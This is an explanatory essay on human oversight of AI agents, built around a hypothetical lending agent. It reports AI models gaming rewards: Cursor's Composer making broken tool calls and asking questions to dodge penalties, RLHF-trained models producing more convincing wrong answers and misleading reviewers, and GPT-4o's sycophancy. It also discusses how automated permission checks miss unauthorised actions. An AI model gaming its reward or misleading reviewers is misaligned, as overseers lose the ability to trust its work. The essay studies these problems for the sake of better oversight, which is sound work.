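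Suppose 50 of 1,000 refusals are mistakes. If a fifth of the wrongly refused applicants appeal and the officer corrects 90% of those cases, the appeal version corrects nine mistakes. If the signing officers notice and correct 4% of the mistakes, the signature version corrects two. The experiments on labels suggest that applicants would still trust the signature version more, because they are told of a person's review, while applicants in the appeal version are told that a machine decided.

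This ranking depends on how the officers behave. If they read each file properly, caught half the mistakes and fixed 90% of those, the signature version would fix 22 or 23 mistakes and deserve more trust than the appeal. But applicants would get a letter with the same wording whether or not the officers were careful, so they have no way to tell careful signatures from careless ones.

The appeal still leaves 41 of the 50 mistakes in place. A low number of appeals could mean either that the agent is accurate or that applicants don't know they can complain. The lender can find out which by having an officer carefully re-read a random sample of the refusals that nobody appealed. Appeals also reveal only mistakes that hurt the applicant. Someone who gets £8,000 because the agent counted her bonus as monthly pay has no reason to complain until she can't afford the repayments, so the appeal version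 still needs a check on approvals.

To help applicants calibrate their trust, the lender could publish its estimate of how many mistakes the agent makes and the number its officers correct. If the officers in the signature version were careless, the lender would then have to disclose that they had corrected only two of an estimated 50 mistakes.

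## Learning from feedback: when a reviewer's decision teaches the agent

The feedback argument for human oversight is that people's decisions can improve the agent, so a review can benefit later cases as well as the one under review. Suppose a lending agent misreads an applicant's fortnightly payslip, and an officer corrects her income on appeal. That fixes one mistake, but the agent will misread the next fortnightly payslip in the same way unless someone uses the correction to change the agent.

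### Control and feedback

When a reviewer refuses a payment at a checkpoint, the refusal is a form of control because it stops what the agent is doing now. It becomes feedback, which changes what the agent does later, only if the software records the refusal and the lender uses the record, for example to retrain the model or to add an instruction about bonuses to the harness. Otherwise the model will keep proposing the same kind of payment.

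Reviewers can also give feedback without controlling what the agent does. An officer who reads last week's files and marks the incorrect decisions can't recover a payment, but her marks can help train the next version of the agent. She can also take her time, and she may know how the case turned out. The feedback argument therefore supports having people review an agent's work, but it gives no reason to make the agent wait for them.

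A reviewer's decision may be enough to control an agent but give its developers little to learn from. If the officer refuses an £8,000 payment, the developers can't tell from the refusal alone whether she objected to the income, the account number or the size of the loan. A correction such as "monthly income £3,500, not £4,200" shows them which detail was wrong and gives the right figure.

### Corrections in situations the agent creates

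A simple way to teach an agent is to record an expert doing the job and train the agent to copy her. But the agent's mistakes lead to situations that the expert never met. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain that an agent that errs with probability ε per step in the expert's situations can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps. For a loan file with 20 steps and an error rate of 1%, that is up to 4 mistakes, compared with 0.2 if mistakes didn't lead to more mistakes.

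Their algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), collects corrections where the agent needs them:

1. The expert does the task, and the developers train a first agent to copy her.
2. The agent does the task, and the developers record the situations it reaches.
3. The expert gives the action she would have taken in each of those situations.
4. The developers add her answers to all the earlier data, train a new agent on everything, and return to step 2.

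Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space, with a human expert supplying the steering. Each round used one lap, or about 1,000 examples. An agent that only copied the expert's laps didn't improve with more data, because the laps were similar and didn't show how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off the track after 5 rounds and never fell off after 15.

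Loan officers who work well by themselves also leave few examples of how to recover from a mistake. Their files won't show what to do when the income on record is already wrong and an approval letter is in draft. An agent will run into such situations in its own work, which is a good reason to collect corrections from the people who oversee it as it runs.

In the simplest version of DAgger, the agent has full control after the first round, and the expert's answers are only added to the training data. She can therefore show the agent how to recover from a mistake only after it has made one. Such mistakes are harmless in a kart-racing game, but if a lender trained an agent this way, its applicants would bear the risk of the agent's mistakes.

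The mathematical guarantee also depends on whether mistakes are reversible. DAgger limits the extra cost to roughly uTε, where ε is now the error rate in the situations the agent itself reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. For a wrong address, u is small. If one action can ruin the whole run, u can grow with T, and the guarantee is then no better than for plain copying. The lender should therefore collect corrections about payments in a dry run, with the payment step disconnected.

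### Turning comparisons into a reward

DAgger needs an expert who can say exactly what to do, thousands of times. People can often tell which of two attempts is better even when they couldn't do the task themselves. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, built a training method on such comparisons. It uses reinforcement learning, which adjusts an agent towards behaviour that earns more reward. Three processes run at once:

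1. The agent acts, and training adjusts it to earn more of a predicted reward.
2. The software shows a person pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and asks which is better.
3. A separate program, the reward model, learns to predict the person's answers and supplies the predicted reward.

The reward model follows the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. Let R₁ and R₂ be the total predicted rewards of two clips. The probability that the person prefers the first is

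**exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).**

The predicted chance that a person will prefer one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the rewards to minimise the sum of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the answer the person chose. Suppose the model gives a 73% chance that an officer will prefer letter A to letter B. If she prefers A, the penalty is 0.31. If she prefers B, the penalty is 1.31, and the model shifts further towards B than it would have shifted towards A.

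Agents controlling simulated robots did nearly as well with 700 comparisons as agents trained on the tasks' true scores. Contractors took three to five seconds on a typical comparison. The researchers also taught a one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons in under an hour, although they had no formula for rewarding backflips.

The comparisons had to continue during training. When they all came at the start, the reward model learned only part of the goal. In the video game Pong, some agents then learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless rallies. A lender that collected a year's worth of feedback before launch could have a similar problem, because a changed agent makes mistakes that reviewers have not yet judged.

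Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. This caps the predicted probability of either choice at 95%, so an occasional slip doesn't distort the rewards too much. The assumption doesn't help with errors that reviewers share. If officers regularly prefer the more confident of two letters, whether or not it is correct, the reward model will learn to reward confidence.

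Developers now use this general method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to train language models.

### Acceptances as rewards

A developer can also skip the comparisons and treat each approval or refusal as a reward. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes software that does this. One component collects the agent's responses and users' decisions to accept or reject them, another turns those decisions into rewards, and a third updates the model.

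The code editor company Cursor trains two products this way. Its Tab model suggests the programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. In September 2025, Jain reported in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that a version trained on users' decisions made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, users accepted only about 1% more suggestions in total (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and nearly all of the improvement came from withholding suggestions they would have rejected.

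According to ZenML's *Online Reinforcement Learning for Code Completion at Scale*, the goal of the training is to show a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance exceeds a target. Rewards can set such a target. For example, if an acceptance earns 3 points, a rejection loses 1 and showing nothing earns 0, a suggestion is worth making only if its chance of acceptance is above 25%.

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, learns from a wider range of responses. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a cycle that can produce a new version every five hours. Cursor gathers users' interactions with the current version, converts them into rewards, adjusts the model and tests the result before releasing it. In a trial that compared versions on real users, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied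 follow-up messages. An edit that stays in the code is better evidence of quality than a click on "accept". The gains are small, and the company reports them about its own product without margins of error, but they show that a deployed agent can learn from its users within hours.

The training went wrong in two ways. First, Cursor had been discarding examples in which Composer called a tool incorrectly, so Composer was never penalised for them. It began making broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, until Cursor counted those calls as failures. Second, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and it could avoid a penalty for risky code by asking a question instead. It made edits less often, and Cursor had to change the reward to stabilise the rate. A lender whose agent started asking more questions might think it had become suitably cautious, when it had only learned that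 asking questions avoided a penalty.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are hard to cheat because they are trying to get work done, so each attempt to cheat them effectively becomes a bug report. The argument is convincing for a broken tool call, which users will notice, but less so for a mistake they miss or a habit they like.

### What a careless approval teaches

Suppose 5% of an agent's actions are harmful, and its reviewers approve every harmless action but catch only 13.6% of the harmful ones, as Anthropic's testers did. Of 10,000 actions, 500 are harmful. The reviewers refuse 68 of these and approve the other 432, along with all 9,500 harmless actions. Knowing that an action was approved therefore lowers the estimated chance that it is harmful only from 5% to about 4.35% (432 of 9,932).

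| Catch rate | Harmful share of approved actions |
|---|---|
| 13.6% | 4.35% |
| 50% | 2.56% |
| 80% | 1.04% |
| 95% | 0.26% |

The agent learns more from the refusals, because every refused action in this example is harmful. But if the reviewers also wrongly refused 1% of the harmless actions, there would be 95 mistaken refusals, and only 42% of all refusals would be of harmful actions.

Many careless decisions can still be useful if the misses are random. Officers would then refuse about 14 of 100 payslips with misread bonuses and about one of 100 ordinary payslips, and training could pick up that difference. But if every officer overlooks the account number, they will refuse wrong account numbers no more often than right ones, and more data won't help.

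Using approvals as rewards creates a further problem. If an approval earns 1 point and a refusal earns 0, harmful actions average 0.864 points and harmless ones average 1. Training can close that gap by making the agent's actions harmless or by making the harmful ones harder to spot. Both changes earn the same reward, so which one the agent learns may depend on which is easier.

### When approval becomes the target

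Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training for approval makes wrong answers more convincing. They trained small language models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. For the story questions, the reward came from models of human judgements. For the programs, it came from the two easiest tests for each problem, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own. People then judged answers from before and after training, with 3 minutes for each story question and 10 minutes for each program.

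| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved, before training | Wrong answers approved, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general human preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The reviewers didn't get lazier, and those checking programs spent slightly longer after training (558 seconds, up from 540). The trained models made up more plausible evidence about the stories. They also wrote programs that were harder to read and that passed the reviewers' own tests while still being wrong.

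A later re-examination weakens this result considerably. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the code cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer, and that the reward model never saw the story. When they gave the full stories to both the answering model and the reward model, and used a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% in training, and they no longer saw the reward rise while accuracy fell.

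They re-ran only the version with general preferences and didn't repeat the study with human judges. Even with the truncated stories restored in full, the newer model didn't gain reward at the expense of accuracy, so missing information can't be the whole explanation. They also found that the code cut off about a third of the programming problems, but they didn't re-run that task. They accept that training for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and doubt only that the experiment shows how strong that incentive is in ordinary training.

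The flaw they found is still relevant to oversight. A reward model that hasn't seen the story can only reward answers for being convincing, because it can't check whether they are correct. An officer who approves files from the agent's summary, without seeing the payslip, rewards the agent in much the same way.

Other research also finds that training can raise ratings at the expense of honesty. *Machine Bullshit* (2025), a study of misleading language in AI assistants, reports that over 80% of responses got the top rating after RLHF, a 48% increase. In a marketplace test, the same training produced more empty rhetoric, unverified claims, weasel words and paltering (misleading people with true statements). *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses how bias in people's preferences can pass into the reward and then into a model's behaviour.

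The best-known case in a real product is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

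Before the launch, the new model's results on OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and a small trial suggested that users liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' response. It finished the release on 25 April, changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

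The trial was a poor safeguard because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that OpenAI had used in training. If training had taught the model to please people instead of advising them well, those ratings would have gone up. The testers' doubts were useful because they came from a different kind of judgement.

The case shows that a company can train on user feedback, see good ratings and release a worse model. OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment, so it's unclear how much of the damage the thumbs data caused. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help if people come to regret bad advice, but not if they never find out it was bad.

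Sycophancy can also interfere with later oversight. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), asking a model "Are you sure?" changed 4–11% of its answers, although the question contains no new information. An officer who questions a correct income figure might therefore get a wrong one. The paper attributes the changes to RLHF, but this is a conjecture because the researchers couldn't examine the models' internals.

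### Whether tired approvals train agents to be easier to approve

Mitchell and colleagues fear that these effects could form a loop. Tired reviewers approve anything fluent, and developers treat their approvals as evidence of success. Training then favours confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim, which lead reviewers to check even less. This can happen without anyone intending it if developers measure approval when they want correct actions that someone has properly checked.

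Parts of the loop have good support. Reviewers approve many harmful actions, and Cursor trains a deployed agent on its users' responses. The GPT-4o case suggests that training on ratings can push a model towards what people like, though it involved a chatbot and ordinary users rather than an agent and tired reviewers. Mitchell and colleagues themselves call the loop "potential", and no experiment described here shows that training on tired approvals makes an agent's actions harder to check, or that reviewers of such an agent then become less careful.

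Researchers could test this loop directly by training one copy of an agent on decisions from the start of reviewers' sessions and another on decisions made after 50 or more prompts. Rested reviewers, who didn't know which copy they were judging, would then look for the same planted errors in the work of both. If they caught fewer in the second copy's work, that would suggest that training on late-session decisions makes an agent's errors harder to catch, which is the central step of the loop. Following reviewers of each copy for several months would test whether they also become less careful.

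Until someone does this, a lender can watch for warning signs. Mitchell and colleagues propose tracking whether an agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its reviewers show signs of fatigue. This change wouldn't prove that the agent had adapted to its reviewers, because the developers might have asked for shorter summaries.

### Better signals than a click

Mitchell and colleagues accept training on people's preferences only if someone checks the approvals against an independent measure. The lender could give a random sample of approved files to a rested officer who sees the payslips but not the first officer's decision. If she audits 1,000 approved actions, of which 4.35% are harmful, and catches 80% of the harmful ones, she will find about 35 and miss about 9. The harmful share of the remaining approvals then falls to 0.9%. At the earlier figure of $2 a review, this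 audit costs $2,000, and the lender needs it only for the files it wants to train on.

Planted errors can show how reliable an officer's approvals are as training data. If 5% of the agent's proposed actions are harmful, as in the earlier example, an action approved by an officer who catches 80% of the harmful ones still has about a 1% chance of being harmful. If the officer catches only 13.6%, the chance is more than 4%. The lender could give the more careful officer's decisions more weight in training. It must also replace the officers' answers on the planted files with the known correct ones, or the agent will learn to repeat the errors they missed.

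Another remedy is to reward correct results instead of approval. Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness, and those models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong. For the lender, a good reward would be based on whether the agent's income figure matches the employer's payroll record. Loan repayment would be a poorer basis because the lender would have to wait months or years for the outcome.

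An automatic reward can reward the wrong thing, though. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, programs earned rewards by passing two easy tests, and no person rated them during training. Composer's broken tool calls also exploited a gap in an automatic rule. A lender that rewarded its agent for any income figure that matched the file would be rewarding it for agreeing with its own earlier mistake.

AI can also help people give better feedback, such as by writing test cases, criticising an answer or breaking a large task into parts. Wen and colleagues note that researchers had seldom tested such help on subtle, misleading errors. They tested one automated detector, which looks for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. It was almost perfect at spotting flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them, but did little better than guessing on models that had become misleading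 as a side effect of training. A lender that wants to use an AI critic should therefore test it on mistakes the lender's own agent has made, because a critic that catches deliberately created flaws may still miss those mistakes.

### What people add when software can check the result

Even when software can score every result exactly, human feedback can speed up learning because people can tell which failures are closer to success. In the racing game Enduro, an agent that explores at random rarely overtakes another car, so the score gives it little to learn from. Christiano and colleagues found that people rewarded any progress towards overtaking, and the agent trained on their judgements did better than a standard one trained on the score. When they trained a simulated four-legged robot, people preferred clips in which it stood upright, and this helped more than a bonus for staying upright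 that was already part of the score.

People can also teach an agent goals that no automated check covers. Software can confirm that a refusal letter gives the correct income, but it is much harder to write a rule that makes the letter considerate or has it mention a smaller loan when the applicant might want one. Similarly, Jackson and colleagues argue that developers training coding agents can reproduce a programmer's computer quite faithfully but find it much harder to simulate the person using it.

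The most valuable feedback may be about the measure used to judge the agent. GPT-4o's expert testers sensed a fault that OpenAI wasn't measuring, and OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its release process in response to the episode. If an officer points out that the lender's score ignores unaffordable repayments, that one comment could improve the agent more than thousands of approvals, because it would change what every later round of training rewards.

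For the lender, this suggests using payroll records to train the agent on income figures and asking rested officers to compare pairs of letters. Officers at the checkpoint should have a box where they can write what was wrong. The lender can keep the officers' approvals as a record of who released each payment, but shouldn't train the agent on them until someone has audited a sample.

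## Which reasons need a person and not just an accurate check

If the lender could buy an automated check that cost less and caught more harmful actions than any officer it could hire, it would need a reason other than the catch rate to keep an officer at the checkpoint. Such a check is plausible, since auto mode blocked 89% of dangerous commands in Anthropic's coding experiment, while human testers refused 13.6%.

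| Goal | What the check could do | What would still take a person |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing harm | Stop actions that break a known standard | Deciding what counts as harm |
| Legal compliance | Keep logs and apply the lender's limits | Taking part in the decision, where the law requires it |
| Output quality | Find errors and repair some of them | Supplying preferences and facts that nobody has written down |
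| User trust | Make the agent more reliable | Reassuring applicants who want a person involved whatever the error rate |
| Feedback | Mark results that have a right answer | Judging everything else, including the measure of success |

Most of the remaining reasons for involving a person concern either what people want or who may decide and must answer for the result. A better check can be built to reflect some of what people want. But nobody can sue a check or demand an apology from it, however accurate it is, so the reasons about authority and accountability would still hold, if they are good ones.

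### What is left for a person to catch

Once the check has run, a person can prevent only the harm it missed. The testers in Anthropic's experiment refused 14.6% of the commands that auto mode blocked, but only 5.2% (6 of 116) of those it let through. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, and the commands that auto mode missed were probably harder for people to recognise too.

This makes a second, human check expensive. The earlier figures were one harmful action in a thousand and about $2.50 per review. At those rates, a reviewer like these testers is worth paying for if a harmful action would cost more than about $18,400 and there is no auto mode. If auto mode checks actions first, the threshold rises to about $440,000. The lender might still want an officer to look at a payment of that size, but not at an £8,000 loan.

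The argument from user trust also weakens. In a podcast from the Oxford Internet Institute, the legal scholar Johann Laux calls trust in a human overseer misplaced if the human isn't effective. If the automated check accounts for nearly all the errors caught, telling applicants about an officer would invite misplaced trust.

### What people want

A check is accurate only by some standard, which people have to set. The lender's check might stop every loan that takes more than 30% of an applicant's income, but someone at the lender has to choose 30% over 40%.

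Coding agents often seem to lack this kind of guidance. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 completed turns in Claude Code by why the agent stopped. In 35%, it stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches, in 13% to clarify a vague or incomplete request, and in 11% to get approval or confirmation before acting. Some of the questions may have been unnecessary, and a choice between approaches can depend on which one works rather than which one the user prefers. Still, the agent seems to have needed to know what users wanted far more often than it needed their approval.

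An officer can state most preferences before the agent starts, or answer questions in a batch, so preferences rarely justify a checkpoint before each action. Software could also learn to predict her answers. If it were right 19 times out of 20, asking her would make sense only when a wrong guess would have serious consequences or she might have changed her mind. But people often discover what they want only when they see a result, and no earlier record can contain those preferences.

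### Who answers for a mistake

Even an excellent check will miss something, and then someone may have to answer for the harm. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argued that when a learning machine causes harm, nobody may be responsible. Traditionally, a machine's manufacturer or operator is responsible for what it does. But neither can predict, even in principle, how a learning machine will behave, so he concludes that neither can be responsible. Society must then either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or live with a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't cover.

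A checkpoint shows the officer the payment an agent proposes before she approves it, so a person makes the decision without having to predict what the agent will do. But on the account Sterz and colleagues give, she isn't morally responsible for missing an error if she can't see the payslip, so the checkpoint alone doesn't close the responsibility gap.

Matthias also seems to require too much prediction before holding anyone responsible. The owner of an aggressive dog can be to blame for letting it loose in a park, even if they can't predict when it will bite. Similarly, a lender that knows its agent makes one harmful payment in a thousand can be held responsible for choosing to run it at that rate, even if the lender can't predict which payment will be harmful and has no officer at the checkpoint. The responsibility gap is more troubling for kinds of harm that nobody could reasonably have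 expected, but an officer with three seconds per file is unlikely to foresee those either.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, treat the problem as one of design. They start from the debate about autonomous weapons, in which critics feared that nobody would be responsible for the harm such weapons cause. For a system to be under meaningful human control, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two necessary conditions:

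- *Tracking*: the system can respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment.
- *Tracing*: it is always possible to trace an outcome back to at least one person in the chain of design and operation.

The loan agent described earlier, which only maximises the number of loans, fails the tracking condition because it ignores the managers' reasons for refusing some applicants. An attentive officer might fix that, but so might a better objective or the automated check. For the tracing condition, Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven require at least one person somewhere in the chain, who could be the manager who set the payment limit. An agent could therefore meet both conditions without anyone approving individual payments.

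Putting a person at the checkpoint just to have someone answerable can also be unfair to that person. Laux describes Madeleine Elish's idea of the *moral crumple zone*, in which a person absorbs the blame and protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. His example is two Boeing crashes that people first blamed on the pilots. It then emerged that an automated system had kept pushing the nose down and that the pilots had no chance.

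An accurate check would make the officer's position worse, because it removes the mistakes she could easily have caught and leaves her with the ones it missed. Anthropic's testers refused about one in 19 of those. If every payment still carries her name, she will be blamed for nearly all of the remaining harm, although she can prevent hardly any of it. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, a legal study of oversight and fairness under the AI Act, call these appointed overseers "the last and weakest link in the oversight chain". They argue that the organisation using the system should first define and test the overseers' tasks, and be accountable for them.

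An organisation can be liable for an AI system's output even if no person approved it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a man had asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. According to its answer, he could apply for the reduction after buying his ticket. This was against the airline's policy, and the airline refused his claim. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for the chatbot's information, but British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal disagreed and ordered it to pay C$650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation. The tribunal didn't need to find an employee who had approved the answer.

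Corrêa and colleagues point out that liability exists to compensate victims and deter carelessness, and that an AI system can neither pay compensation nor fear the consequences. An airline can do both. The case has limited weight because the tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts and the chatbot only gave information. But if a company is liable for a chatbot's wrong answer that no employee saw, it is hard to see why it wouldn't also be liable for a payment that an AI system made without an employee seeing it.

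Being answerable for a decision involves more than paying compensation. An applicant may also want to know why the agent refused her, and a company can take responsibility for an explanation only through its people. Someone at the lender must be able to find out what the agent did, say whether the decision was right, and change it if it wasn't. That person needs the logs, enough time and real authority, but can review the decision after it has been made.

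People can also give authority in advance. A customer who sets up a standing order authorises years of payments without approving each one. The lender's manager can authorise all loans up to £5,000, and software can enforce the limit. Similarly, organisations using Claude Code can list actions that Anthropic's auto mode must block even if a user asks for them. Advance authority is weaker in cases the manager did not consider, such as a loan application from her brother.

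Some decisions may also be wrong to delegate at all. Many people think no machine should kill without a human command, even if it would choose targets more accurately than a soldier. If they are right, a check could not replace the person, however many errors it caught. Authority and answerability are therefore still reasons to involve people when a check is accurate. Apart from decisions like these, though, they mostly require people who set the agent's limits, can stop it and must explain what it did, not someone who approves each action.

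### Whether applicants are owed a human hearing

A decision much less serious than killing someone, such as refusing a loan, may still give the person affected a claim to human attention. In the same podcast, Ali Shah of the consultancy Accenture says that having somebody who helped make the decision, for instance on a bank loan, is central to the "social covenant" between people. On this view, the lender owes a refused applicant a hearing with someone who takes her reasons seriously and has the power to change the outcome.

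Fairness is one argument for such a hearing. Corrêa and colleagues distinguish three ways oversight might make decisions fairer: countering discrimination, making someone accountable, or bringing in empathy. They illustrate empathy with a teacher who notices that a student keeps underperforming and talks to the student. She learns of a problem, such as having to care for siblings, and offers extended deadlines. Someone who applied fixed standards would have penalised the student instead.

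The teacher has an advantage partly because she asked, which an agent could also do. If an automated hearing gathered such facts and adjusted deadlines correctly more often than teachers do, the agent would make better decisions. But the student still wouldn't get another person's recognition that his reasons matter. Whether the school owes him that recognition is a moral question, and comparing error rates can't settle it.

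The claim has limits even for someone who accepts it. Empathy can be selective, because an officer may feel more for applicants who resemble her. Corrêa and colleagues distinguish empathy from fairness, which involves treating people by consistent standards. An officer who glances at a file for three seconds shows the applicant no respect. Some applicants would also prefer the more accurate decision, or would rather not explain a divorce to a stranger.

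The argument for a right to a hearing is therefore most convincing when the applicant can choose whether to use it. It supports having an officer hear appeals, but it supports a hearing before the decision only if waiting for an appeal would do serious harm, for example if the applicant would lose her home after a refusal. The officer also needs guidance on what to consider. Corrêa and colleagues note that, in a case about automated checks on airline passengers, the EU's Court of Justice said member states must give the officials who do individual reviews "clear and precise rules".

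Countering discrimination mostly means catching errors, and software that compares thousands of decisions can do this better than a loan officer who sees one file at a time. But people still have to decide what the software should look for. Corrêa and colleagues describe individual fairness, which gives people with the same attributes similar results, and group fairness, which aims for proportionally similar results across groups. A lender may be unable to achieve both if two groups differ in average income. The software can measure how far the lender falls short on each, but the lender has to choose between them and defend its choice to the people it disadvantages.

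### Whether the check is as good as supposed

The thought experiment assumes a check that is more accurate than every available reviewer, but a real check may be more accurate for some actions and not for others. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested auto mode by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the check in response and reports that its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) found that an earlier version of the check missed 81.0% of unauthorised actions on AmPermBench, their benchmark of deliberately ambiguous requests. They consider this rate not directly comparable with Anthropic's 17% on real traffic. It isn't clear that an outside reviewer would do better on ambiguous requests, but the user who made the request can explain what she meant.

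A check may also make the same mistakes as the agent, especially if both run on similar models. If the layout of a payslip leads the agent to read an annual bonus as monthly pay, a check built on the same model may misread it too. If the check shares 30% of the agent's mistakes and catches 95% of the others, it catches 66.5% of all the agent's mistakes (0.7 × 0.95).

A test with invented errors has the same weakness here as it does for AI critics. It could miss this problem and show a catch rate of 95%, so the lender would expect 50 of every 1,000 mistakes to get through when the true number is 335.

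Developers can reduce the overlap by giving the check different information. The version that Ji and colleagues describe received the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's reasoning, so a persuasive but wrong rationale couldn't affect its result. It also didn't receive the output of the agent's tools. That omission would be a serious drawback for the lender, because a check without the payslip can't detect that the agent misread it.

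An officer may catch errors that two similar models share, even if she misses more errors overall. This is a reason to have a different kind of checker, which needn't be human. A model from another developer or a simple program that compares the income on file with payroll records might work.

A false alarm from 1980 shows the value of independent evidence. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) describes how computers indicated that over 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America, and bomber crews rushed to their stations. People found the error by comparing different warning systems. The paper presents this as a case for human control, but a person with only the faulty display would have had little to go on.

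Someone also has to verify the check itself. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* warns that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, so people may struggle to understand and verify the oversight. It also calls for evaluations that still work when a model can tell it is being tested. The lender could have an officer audit a sample of the check's decisions each week. She could spend an hour on one file, since her review wouldn't delay any payment.

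### The dispute over full autonomy

Even if the lender's officers left the checkpoint, the agent would still have firm limits. In a 2025 paper, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, which lack such limits. They define these as agents that can write and run their own code beyond predefined constraints.

They describe five levels of control. At the lowest, a model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second level the model chooses which path the program takes, at the third which tools to use and how, and at the fourth whether to continue. At the highest it creates and runs new code. They review possible benefits and risks for 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety, and find that the risks to people grow as users hand over control.

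Their security argument shows why they draw the line at agents that write new code. At the four lower levels, developers control the code an agent can use, so they can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes and runs its own code without restriction could cause a breach that developers didn't foresee.

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that others favour full autonomy. Some think that building fully autonomous agents would help explain human intelligence, or that strong AI could counterbalance human error and irrationality. Others hope that artificial general intelligence, which some expect to be fully autonomous, will help solve problems such as climate change and hunger. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should keep some control over any such system.

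Their conclusion that full autonomy has "no clear benefit" is stronger than their evidence supports. They find that more autonomy can improve assistance and efficiency, and they rely on earlier research and product descriptions without measuring how often agents at each level of autonomy do harm. The case for keeping some constraint is stronger than the case that every transfer of control adds risk. If the lender replaces an officer who misses most harmful payments with a check that catches most of them, the agent does less damage even though people approve fewer of its actions.

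Replacing an officer with an automated check doesn't necessarily make the agent more autonomous. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) holds that an agent gains autonomy only as outside direction or oversight becomes weaker or less frequent. A strict automated check on every payment might provide stronger oversight than a tired officer.

Anthropic argues against rules that would require people to approve every action. It says it is too early to mandate particular forms of involvement, and that people need to be able to monitor an agent effectively and intervene. It estimates that people had some involvement in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none.

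Anthropic's explanation is that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. That is plausible, but the figures also mean people are less involved in the work that is hardest to check. The figures don't show whether the people who are still involved could intervene in time.

The two positions are compatible. Mitchell and colleagues want reliable ways to override agents, clear limits on what agents can do, and people who are able to say no, but they don't ask for approval of every action. Anthropic also wants simple ways to intervene. Both positions depend on someone being able to stop an agent even when nobody has been approving each of its actions. The lender can test this on an ordinary working day by asking a manager, without warning, to stop its agent, and then counting the payments that still go out.

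## Where the goals conflict

The lender wants one approve button to stop harmful payments, satisfy the law, improve decisions, reassure applicants and produce training data. Some changes that help one goal make another harder to reach. How badly the goals conflict depends largely on how many actions the agents send to each officer.

### A complete record and an exhausted reviewer

Suppose a compliance manager at a lender, worried about lawsuits, requires a person to approve everything the lender's AI agents do, so that each action is recorded with the approver's name and the time. If the lender runs 50 agents and each proposes 20 actions an hour, one officer would have to approve 1,000 actions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. She would approve nearly all of them without reading them, including a payment to the wrong account.

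If the manager sends people only the riskiest 10%, they still have 100 reviews to do every hour. At two minutes each, that is 200 minutes of work, enough to keep more than three officers busy without a break. A single officer would have 36 seconds per review if she never paused, or 27 if she spent a quarter of each hour on other things. If she took two minutes per review, she would finish 30 an hour and leave 70 undone. After eight hours, 560 would be waiting, which is nearly 19 hours of work.

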